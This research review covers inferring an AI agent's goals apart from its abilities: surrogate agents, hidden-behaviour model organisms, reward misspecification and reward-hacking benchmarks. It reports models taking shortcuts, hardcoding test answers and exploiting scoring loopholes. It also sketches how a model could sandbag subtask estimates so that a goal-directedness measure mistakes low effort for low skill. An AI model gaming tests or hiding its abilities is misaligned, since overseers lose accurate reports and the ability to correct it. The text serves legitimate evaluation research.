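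One reason is that most of these biases did not change where the agent ended up. The researchers suggest that an observer who sees the destination can identify the best square even if the route was odd. Among the noise-free agents, the exact planner did worst on the myopic one (87.5%), which sometimes fails to detect the largest reward. Limits on ability are probably harder to correct for when they change the outcome than when they change only the route.

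For an observer of an AI system, the procedure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent plans the same way in the known and unknown tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption even for people, who may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. The second is that the observer is right about the agent's goal in the known tasks. Instructing an AI system to win a game does not guarantee that it wants to win. If it secretly wants something else, the observer will mistake its lack of interest for a lack of ability and carry that error over to every other task.

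### Inferring how far the agent looks ahead

A general planner with thousands of adjustable parameters needs a lot of data. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead assumes that how the agent plans is known, and infers a single number, the agent's budget, which is how long it plans before it acts.

In their introductory example, an agent in a maze goes to a blue star when it is the only star. When there is also an orange star, the agent goes to that one, so it seems to prefer orange. But when the path to the orange star is hard to find, though no longer than before, the agent goes to the blue star again. No optimal agent would behave like this, whatever its reward function. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this behavior either, because it does not account for how hard it is to work out an action's value. An agent that prefers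 orange but looks only a few moves ahead would behave this way.

The observer does not know the budget, so the model averages over all possible budgets:

P(action | state, goal) = Σ P(budget) × π(action | state, goal, budget)

The observer then searches for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable. This would normally require a separate surrogate for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which refine an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 moves ahead passes through depths 1 to 19, so one run supplies the predictions for all 20 budgets.

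The method was tested on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits of unknown value. The observer inferred how far ahead the agents looked almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves in new positions. A Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and a model that always looked 20 moves ahead predicted 16%. These were ideal conditions, since the agents used exactly the planning method that the observer assumed. The paper attributes the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred values of the exits, although some errors were unavoidable because the agents chose partly at random. If the paper's explanation is right, an observer can measure an agent's ability precisely and still be wrong about what it wants.

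Two tests with human data suggest the same. In a word game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget here is the number of rounds of reasoning about what the other player will understand. The model inferred that the weakest players described colours literally, while stronger ones sometimes took the listener's view into account. Yet it identified the colour a speaker meant only slightly more often than a model with no such reasoning, 84.0% of the time compared with 83.3%.

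In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available for each move. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 42.1% for a model without any search. Every player was assumed to want to win, so the results show that behaviour can reveal ability when the goal is known, but not that it can reveal both ability and goal.

A budget is also a narrow description of ability. It can represent one agent searching further than another, but an observer would have to add a skill such as lock picking to the planner by hand.

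### Training checkpoints as surrogates of graded ability

In reinforcement learning, a network starts out acting at random and gradually improves. Copies saved along the way, called checkpoints, preserve intermediate levels of skill, so training produces a range of abilities as a by-product. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) used checkpoints to prepare an agent for partners of unknown ability.

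The experiment used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. The researchers trained 32 agents from different random starting points, each by playing with copies of itself. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half of its final score, and at the end. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 copies. The different starting points produced different habits, such as which way to step aside in a narrow passage, and saving the agents at three stages provided different levels of skill.

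The checkpoints made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups delivered when the new agent worked with partners it had not met in training:

| Partner | Trained with checkpoints | Trained only with finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied skilled agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

When all the training partners were fully trained, varying their network designs only raised the agent's score with the model that imitates human players from 4.7 to 7.0. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained with checkpoints also scored significantly higher than the one trained without them.

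Strouse and colleagues' results suggest that partly trained agents resemble less skilled players closely enough to stand in for them. This is useful to an observer inferring a goal, although the study did not test goal inference and all the partners had the same goal, delivering soup. Using checkpoints also reduces the training needed to model ability, because one run per goal supplies surrogates at every level.

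A checkpoint may still be weak in a different way from the target agent. For example, a half-trained network makes erratic mistakes, while a fully trained agent with limited vision makes consistent ones. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population to cover the possible strategies.

Checkpoints have only the skills that their training run produced. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes this problem in a cooking game whose recipes could include tomatoes. One population of simulated partners never learned any strategy that used them. A generative model trained on this population to produce more varied partners also produced none that used tomatoes. Agents that had practised with either set of partners cooperated poorly with people. Similarly, an observer who adds surrogates with abilities between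 those of the weakest and the strongest will still miss any route that the strongest one never found.

### Surrogates made from the target agent's own weights

If the observer has access to the target agent's weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), the surrogates can start with nearly all of the agent's skills. The observer copies the agent once for each candidate goal and trains each copy a little further to pursue its goal. This also takes much less compute than training a surrogate from scratch.

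Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large set of models in this way for *AuditBench*, although for a different purpose. They needed models with known hidden behaviours to test methods of uncovering them. They started from one language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these resemble goals, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, while others, such as inventing citations, are closer to habits. The researchers left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

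The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways. One group of models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other group learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 behaviours × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, each model showed that behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

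This is good evidence that a modest amount of extra training can give a capable model a new tendency. Anyone building surrogates should also copy the comparison with the original model, because it shows how much of the behaviour was there before the extra training.

Two copies with the same hidden behaviour can also act differently because of how they acquired it. Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI agent question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With the most successful tool, the agent found the behaviour in 58.0% of runs across all models, but in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents. Models trained on documents also confessed more readily than those trained on conversations. An observer who trains several surrogates per goal to measure accidental differences should therefore also vary the training method.

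#### When the copy keeps the original goal

A copy of the target agent starts out with the target's goal, and further training may not remove it. This can produce a wrong verdict even when the observer has closed the gap in ability. In the fork example, the target wants to reach A and goes left on 90% of its trips, while a capable agent that wants B goes left on 50%. Suppose the observer trains one copy of the target for B, but the training affects only a tenth of its choices, so it goes left on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of trips. The observer trains another copy for A using demonstrations by a less able agent, which lowers its share of left trips from 90% to 80%. The copy trained for B is then the closer match to the target, and the observer wrongly infers that the target wants B.

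The KL divergence from the target agent is 0.037 nats per trip for the A surrogate and 0.007 for the B surrogate. The evidence therefore favours B, the wrong goal, by 0.029 nats per trip, and after 100 trips the expected log odds correspond to about 19 to 1 for B. The supposed B surrogate fits so well because it still mostly pursues A. Checking absolute fit would not reveal the problem, since both surrogates fit the agent closely.

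The observer can detect a surrogate that doesn't pursue its intended goal by testing the surrogates before comparing them with the target agent. If A and B are equally easy to reach and the copy trained for B keeps going to A, it is not a surrogate for B. The scenarios in AuditBench served as this kind of check.

A copy that has fully adopted the new goal may still be less skilled at pursuing it. If the target agent trained for months to earn money, a copy retrained to raise money for a hospital can use everything the agent knows about trading, while one retrained to design bridges can use little of what the agent practised. The capability gap would therefore be smaller for candidate goals closer to what the agent has practised, which would bias the inference toward those goals.

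### Varying goal and ability together

An observer who is unsure about the target agent's ability can look for tests whose results depend only on its goal or only on its ability. To find them, the observer builds a surrogate for every combination of goal and ability and runs them all on the same tests. The surrogates' ability can be varied by using different checkpoints, search budgets or model sizes. Mantik and colleagues used such a grid of four surrogates to infer goal and ability jointly in Treasure, but they used it in a single game, where both factors affected the result.

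In a constructed example, goal A is to collect red gems and goal B is to collect yellow ones. In test 1, a difficult shortcut leads to both a red gem and a yellow gem, and the observer counts how often each surrogate takes the shortcut. In test 2, a red gem and a yellow gem are equally close to the agent, which can take only one, and the observer counts how often the agent takes the red one.

| Test | Goal of the surrogate | Low ability | Medium ability | High ability |
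|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: takes the short cut | A | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| 1: takes the short cut | B | 5% | 25% | 78% |
| 2: takes the red gem | A | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 2: takes the red gem | B | 20% | 15% | 10% |

In test 1, the rate rises steeply with ability and hardly depends on the goal, so the test measures ability. Test 2 measures the goal, which changes the rate by at least 40 percentage points at every ability level, while ability never changes it by more than 15.

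The target agent then goes through each test ten times. It takes the short cut eight times and the red gem seven times. If all six combinations of goal and ability are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives:

| Evidence | Probability of high ability | Probability of goal A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Test 1 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Test 2 | 0.34 | 0.999 |
| Both tests | 0.995 | over 0.9999 |

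Test 1 helps identify the goal by measuring the agent's ability, even though it can't tell the goals apart by itself. Test 2 alone gives odds of about 800 to 1 for A. Once test 1 shows that the agent is highly able, the odds rise to about 29,000 to 1, because the two goals lead to the most different choices at high ability.

An observer who had built only the medium-ability surrogates would misread test 1. The surrogate for A takes the short cut 30% of the time and the surrogate for B takes it 25% of the time, so eight short cuts in ten attempts would favour A by 3.7 to 1. If the agent kept taking the short cut at the same rate, the odds would exceed 500,000 to 1 after 100 attempts. These odds would favour the right goal only by luck, because if the two surrogates' rates had been swapped, the same behaviour would have favoured B just as strongly.

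The grid can also show which tests are misleading when used alone. Suppose the rate in some other test rises with ability from 20% to 80% under goal A and falls from 80% to 20% under goal B. A target agent with a rate of 80% is then either a strong agent that wants A or a weak one that wants B. The reversal in Treasure could arise this way. An observer who has already measured the agent's ability with test 1 can tell the strong agent from the weak one.

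The main drawback is the number of runs. If the observer runs each surrogate 200 times on each test, the standard error of each rate is at most 3.5 percentage points, and the twelve rates in the example take 2,400 runs. Ten goals and five ability levels would take 20,000. The design also treats ability as a single scale. A target agent that plans well but navigates poorly might do as well as the strongest surrogate on one test and as badly as the weakest on another. The observer would then need to vary each of the surrogates' skills separately.

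### Agents stronger than every surrogate

If the target agent takes the shortcut in test 1 on 97% of its attempts, it is probably more able than any of the surrogates. To interpret its choices in test 2, the observer has to estimate how a surrogate of that ability would behave. As the surrogates' ability increases, the rate at which they take the red gem rises from 60% to 75% for those with goal A and falls from 20% to 10% for those with goal B. If these trends continue, the rates at the target's ability might be about 80% and 5%, and an agent that took the red gem 80% of the time would seem to want A.

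This estimate depends on the shape of the curve that the observer assumes. To see how much the shape matters, the observer can predict the strongest surrogate's rate from the rates of the weaker ones. In test 1, the rates for goal A at low and medium ability are 5% and 30%. Adding the same number of percentage points at each level gives 55% at high ability, while multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 78%. The real rate is 80%, so the second rule works much better here. Beyond the strongest surrogate's ability, the observer has no more results for choosing between such rules.

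Even the right curve for the known levels can fail at the next one, because greater ability may bring a new option. Suppose that a very able agent discovers that it can trade one red gem for two yellow ones. If it wants yellow gems, it will now take the red gem nearly every time. None of the surrogates ever found the trade, so the rates for goal B fall steadily from 20% to 10% and give no hint that they are about to jump. (Real agents have shown such sudden changes of strategy, as described under "Experiments in which the same objective yields different behaviour as capability rises".)

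An observer can reduce this risk by choosing tests in which extra ability gives the agent little advantage. If the test ends as soon as the agent takes a gem, and the agent knows that it can't keep or trade what it took, a more able agent has no better way of getting yellow gems than to take the yellow one. This fails if the observer has overlooked a way to trade.

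## Experiments in which the same objective yields different behaviour as capability rises

An agent can abruptly change its strategy as its ability grows, even though its objective stays the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) demonstrated this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents of different abilities on the same proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designers wanted. They then scored each agent's behaviour on the true reward, which measured what the designers actually wanted. An agent that earns a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not intend is reward hacking.

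### Nine proxy rewards

The experiments used four simulators, in which an agent drove some of the cars on a busy road, set social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, played the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Pan and colleagues wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and varied the agent's ability, mainly by changing the size of its neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

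| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
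| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden shifts phase transitions. At a certain network size, the proxy reward rose rapidly, the true reward dropped rapidly, and the agent's behaviour usually changed visibly.

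The experiments also varied three other aspects of ability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, more training at first raised both the proxy reward and the true reward, but later raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. The proxy in this case gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks had done no harm with the same proxy, so two ways of making an agent more able can have different effects. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

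### The car that stopped merging

In one traffic task, human-driven cars fill a highway and a self-driving car has to join them from a side road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge, which slightly slows the cars behind. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the side road and leave it there. The highway traffic no longer has to slow down, so the average speed rises, but the average journey gets longer because one car never arrives.

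Average speed and average travel time can both rise, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 19 cars on the highway and one on the side road each have a kilometre to travel. If the side-road car merges, it averages 15 metres per second and the others average 20. If it stops instead, the others average 22, and it is still waiting after five minutes.

| Behaviour | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time (true goal) |
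|---|---|---|
| The car merges | 19.75 m/s | 51 seconds |
| The car stops | 20.9 m/s | 58 seconds |

The stopped car lowers the average speed, but the other 19 cars more than offset this. A network too small to learn this trade-off merges instead.

The proxy in the merging task was unusually bad because it correlated negatively with the true reward. In most of the tasks Pan and colleagues checked, the two had a strong positive correlation, but reward hacking still occurred.

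The COVID agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before many people were in intensive care, and so kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This is better public health policy by most standards, but it scored badly on the true reward, which included the political damage from strict rules at a time when few people seemed ill.

In the insulin task, the true reward fell without a sudden shift. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk of an emergency but raised the total cost. In Riverraid, when the proxy penalized shooting, larger networks improved both the proxy and true rewards because their agents dodged obstacles better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

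### What a weaker surrogate would predict

The merging task suggests how goal inference could go wrong, though Pan and colleagues did not study this. Surrogates below the transition merge whether they were trained to maximize average speed or to shorten journeys. A stronger target agent that maximizes average speed stops the car instead, so its behaviour matches neither kind of surrogate and it seems to have some other goal.

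Suppose the observer has three weak surrogates, each with a different goal. The surrogate for short journeys stops the car on 2% of its approaches to the highway, the one for average speed on 4%, and the one for keeping the car off the highway on 80%. Each time the target agent stops the car, the odds of the third goal over average speed, which is the true goal, grow by a factor of 20. If the odds start even, they reach 8,000 to 1 after three stops.

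The observer would also struggle to interpret a weak target agent that maximizes average speed. This agent merges on 96% of its approaches, while an agent with the intended goal merges on 98%. The observer would need to watch about 580 approaches before the expected log odds corresponded to 99 to 1. During that time the agent would look well aligned, and the observer would learn little about what it would do with a larger network.

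A different test could distinguish the goals without a stronger surrogate. If the highway is empty, stopping the car no longer speeds up anyone else. An agent that maximizes average speed should then merge, while one whose goal is to keep the car off the highway should still stop. But to design this test, the observer has to think of the reason for stopping, which the weak surrogates never discovered.

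Pan and colleagues tested whether comparing an agent with a weaker one can reveal reward hacking. Their trusted policy was a small or medium-sized network that behaved acceptably. A detector ran another agent and repeatedly measured how far that agent's choice of action differed from the trusted policy's in the same situation. They measured success by the probability that the detector scores a problematic agent higher than an acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing.

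Using the average difference over a run, the detector scored 52.7% on the merging task and 45.2% on the COVID task. Using the range of differences within a run instead, it scored 71.4% and 88.1% on those tasks, but only 57.1% on another traffic task. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but the results still suggest that the size of a difference from a weaker agent is an unreliable basis for detection.

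### A theorem about capability and proxy rewards

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a flawed proxy reward must cause a catastrophe. The results apply to "consequentialist" rewards, which depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent produced it. In the paper's model, a designer chooses the proxy reward once, and an agent that fully understands its environment then maximizes that reward.

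The theory compares this agent with one that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might change the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold between these two cases. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence.

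Their first theorem concerns how much a proxy must convey about the true reward to keep the agent above the threshold:

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

V† is the safety threshold. V̄ is the average true reward when an agent maximizes the best reward that is unrelated to the designer's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that true reward. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with the given probabilities. The number p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. When p is small, most outcomes are out of reach in any given environment, so the proxy has to rank many acceptable alternatives correctly.

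The size of this requirement depends on the numbers. If p is one in a million, V† is 0.5 and the last term is 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. A designer could easily supply that. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far higher, because identifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. Their argument holds only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among all possible outcomes.

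The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the values of others. Real reward models are useful because similar outcomes tend to have similar values. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but treats the groups as unrelated. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain very large if similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same environments, and they leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

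A third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, covers limited capability. In its setting, the agent incurs a penalty for moving away from a set of harmless default policies. If some of the defaults can turn out better than others, there is a proxy and a strength of optimization with which the agent does better than the defaults, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem does not show that any particular proxy is useful.

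This third setting is closer to how companies train language models. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed weights. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly maximize a reward after deployment, and leave open when it is safe. Their theorems therefore support the general pattern that Pan and colleagues found, but do not show at what level of ability a real system's behaviour would change, or whether the change would be sudden.

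### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking in language models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 link reward hacking more clearly to reinforcement learning than to capability in general. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, sets out to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but models could also take shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or copying an answer from a file that was not part of the task. The table shows how often six of the models completed tasks correctly and how often they took shortcuts.

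| Model | Success | Shortcuts, standard tasks | Shortcuts, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally successful, yet only o3 took shortcuts on the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and shortcuts was only about 0.26. (METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, as described under "Reading goals from what deployed and tested systems did".)

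The two DeepSeek models are more informative to compare because they share an architecture and the first stage of training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero took shortcuts about 23 times as often, and the gap was similar in all four groups of tasks. But the models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman describes the result as an association. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, calls the comparison suggestive and declines to infer an effect of model size from differences between models that also vary in training, prompts and tasks.

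Measuring the same model before and after reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained three models on a number puzzle with a loophole in its scoring, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. One model, Qwen3-8B, had a reward hacking rate of 0.03 after learning from example solutions and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. The larger and coding-specialized models were more vulnerable, but three models are too few to separate the effects of size and specialization.

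### Where stronger models hack less

Other studies found that reward hacking fell or stayed level as models improved. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models difficult programming problems and let them view and edit the tests. Across ten models, the rate of reward hacking showed no significant trend with release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems hacked less often.

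Every model was given the same problems, so a stronger model had less need to cheat. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that reward hacking has moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer. Nine of their 154 problems had flawed tests that rejected some correct answers. Each of three commercial coding agents wrote expected answers directly into its programs on two to four of these nine problems, but on at most 2.1% of the other 145.

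Thaman's results on hard tasks support this explanation. These tasks offered the same shortcuts as the standard tasks, but an honest solution took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the hard tasks, including both Claude models that had taken none on the standard ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five models in text-based games, where the rate of shortcuts rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games.

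In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found less reward hacking in stronger models, but their measure may partly reflect inability rather than hacking. Coding agents worked on 30 projects, from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the hidden tests combined those features. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus that on the hidden tests.

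In SpecBench, all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in project size. Some agents clearly cheated, including one that stored the answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. But a weak agent that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would also have a gap. Gabor and colleagues reviewed suspicious programs by hand and found that some legitimate attempts passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. The SpecBench trend therefore doesn't by itself show that weaker models are more inclined to cheat.

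These results complicate the use of surrogates because either the weaker or the stronger agent may be the one that cheats. Suppose a surrogate and a more capable target agent have the same sole objective, passing the tests. The surrogate may cheat on a problem that is too hard for it, while the target agent solves it honestly. But if cheating itself takes skill, the target agent may cheat while the surrogate solves the problem honestly.

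### Gradual and sudden changes

Comparisons between finished models provide little evidence about whether reward hacking appears suddenly, because ability differs greatly from one model to the next. Thaman found a sharp rise in reward hacking when a model had to complete five linked steps instead of four. The fifth step was the first that the model could not check for itself, so the rise probably came from the structure of the tasks.

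*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two models trained to solve programming problems in a setting where they could exploit the scoring. For about the first 10 training steps, they tried to hack the reward and failed. They then turned to legitimate solutions until about step 25, when they returned to hacking with a strategy that worked. The pattern appeared in five repeated runs of each model. An observer whose surrogates came from checkpoints around step 20 would expect an agent with this objective to solve problems legitimately, and would be more confident in that prediction after extrapolating the trend from step 10 to step 20.

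A small model may also show little of the behaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) questioned models directly to measure whether they had learned how to exploit a reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.10 on this measure at the end of training, and it hacked the reward at a rate of 0.08. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, drawn from three families, scored between 0.60 and 0.82. An observer using a surrogate built from the smallest model would have little behaviour to extrapolate from.

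The best evidence that weaker models can provide a warning comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploited a loophole. Models that exploited loopholes more often before training did not necessarily reach onset earlier, because its timing also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem.

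Deng and colleagues' simulator tracks the probabilities that the model will answer each problem correctly, hack the reward or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers and adjusts the probabilities for all the problems according to which answers earned the most reward. The team fitted these adjustments to ten runs of the smaller model, then used a sample of answers the larger model gave before training to predict when it would start hacking the reward under eight new training set-ups.

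| Method of prediction | Median error in onset | Rank correlation across set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted to the smaller model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the larger model | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulator predicted onset better than five real runs of the larger model did, partly because onset varied so much between runs that five gave only a rough estimate. So a weaker model can predict a change even when it is fairly abrupt within one run.

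However, Deng and colleagues already knew which loopholes to look for, and the smaller model's training runs contained examples of hacking. Their method predicts when a known behaviour will become dominant. In the merging task, the surrogates below the transition had not learned to stop the car, so an observer would not have known to look for that behaviour and would have had no examples for estimating how it would spread.

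## Measurements on language models that separate inability from a different goal

An observer can sometimes avoid training surrogates by measuring a language model's separate skills and calculating how well it would do if it used them fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested this approach on tasks with simulated blocks. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A model can therefore do a task badly and still be fully goal-directed, as long as it does the best it can.

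### Performance relative to the model's own abilities

The measure places a model's result on a scale that runs from random behaviour to full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (ceiling − random)

"Actual" is the model's average result, "random" is the average result of an agent that acts at random, and "ceiling" is the best average result that an agent with the model's relevant abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged the model's abilities.

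Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 10, 9, 6 and 5 cm tall. Random pairs average 15.0 cm, and a perfect agent would build a tower of 19.0 cm. The model is poor at estimating heights, so even its best efforts would average only 18.0 cm. Its towers average 17.1 cm. Its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its best efforts would achieve, which is 2.1/3.0, or 0.70. Measured against the perfect agent, the same towers would score 2.1/4.0, or 0.53, so the model's poor height estimates would be mistaken for weaker pursuit of the goal.

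The ceiling acts as a surrogate with the right goal and the target agent's own abilities, so it removes the capability gap. Everitt and colleagues calculate it only for the goal they gave the model, but an observer could calculate one for every candidate goal. If the candidate were "build the lowest tower" and the ceiling for that goal were 12.0 cm, the same towers would score −0.70. Poor estimates could lower the score to about zero but could not easily make it strongly negative.

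#### How the simulation builds the ceiling

In the simplest task, the model builds the tallest two-block tower it can from three, four or five blocks. The blocks' heights, which lie between 5 and 10 cm, are not given, but the model can measure any block any number of times. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading per block, a 9 cm block appears shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to less than 1%.

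The researchers first give the model a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then repeat the following steps 10,000 times:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at building a tower.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the model's errors on the separate task.
3. Stack the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record the tower's true height.
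4. Stack two blocks chosen at random, and record that height too.

The average from step 3 is the ceiling, and the average from step 4 is the random baseline.

Three other tasks require the model to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model knows the heights and only has to name an arrangement. In the second, it also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. In the third, it has to measure the blocks and build the towers. To find the ceiling for these tasks, the researchers also tested how many arrangements a model could list, how accurately it calculated their heights, how reliably it picked the best one and how accurately it built a prescribed arrangement.

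#### Abilities that the models did not use

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to measure the blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall could be due to chance.

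The models often measured too little. Each took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them. In a run of the simplest task, the same model measured the two tallest of four blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

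The measure also ranked models differently from their raw results. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a prescribed arrangement almost perfectly, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. They therefore received lower goal-directedness scores than less skilled builders with similar results. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, so the measure seems to capture something that isn't specific to one task.

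A model might also do worse on the larger task because long conversations degrade its performance. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the larger task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash did not in some conditions.

Another experiment changed only the instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when told to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement doesn't teach a model how to measure blocks, so the improvement must have come from ability it already had. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below its ceiling.

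All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, so systematic testing was difficult.

#### When the measured abilities are wrong

The calculation treats a model's result on a subtask as the limit of its ability, but a model may hold back on subtasks too. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged three readings and submitted the result, though it could have taken thirty. Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks require less motivation than large ones. The shortfalls they found support this, because a model that made equally little effort on both would score close to 1.

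A model that deliberately hid its ability could exploit the same weakness. Suppose that, in the four-block example, it made its height estimates bad enough to lower the ceiling from 18.0 to 17.1 cm. Its towers would then get a perfect score, and the observer would conclude that it was trying hard but measuring badly.

A low score has several possible causes as well. A model may not know how to combine the subtasks, although the researchers thought, from reading the logs, that this was rare. In the two-tower tasks, they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. Suppose an agent with one reading per block could average at most 17.1 cm. A model whose goal is to build the tallest tower it can with one reading per block would then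 be using its abilities fully, even though it scores 0.70 on the stated goal.

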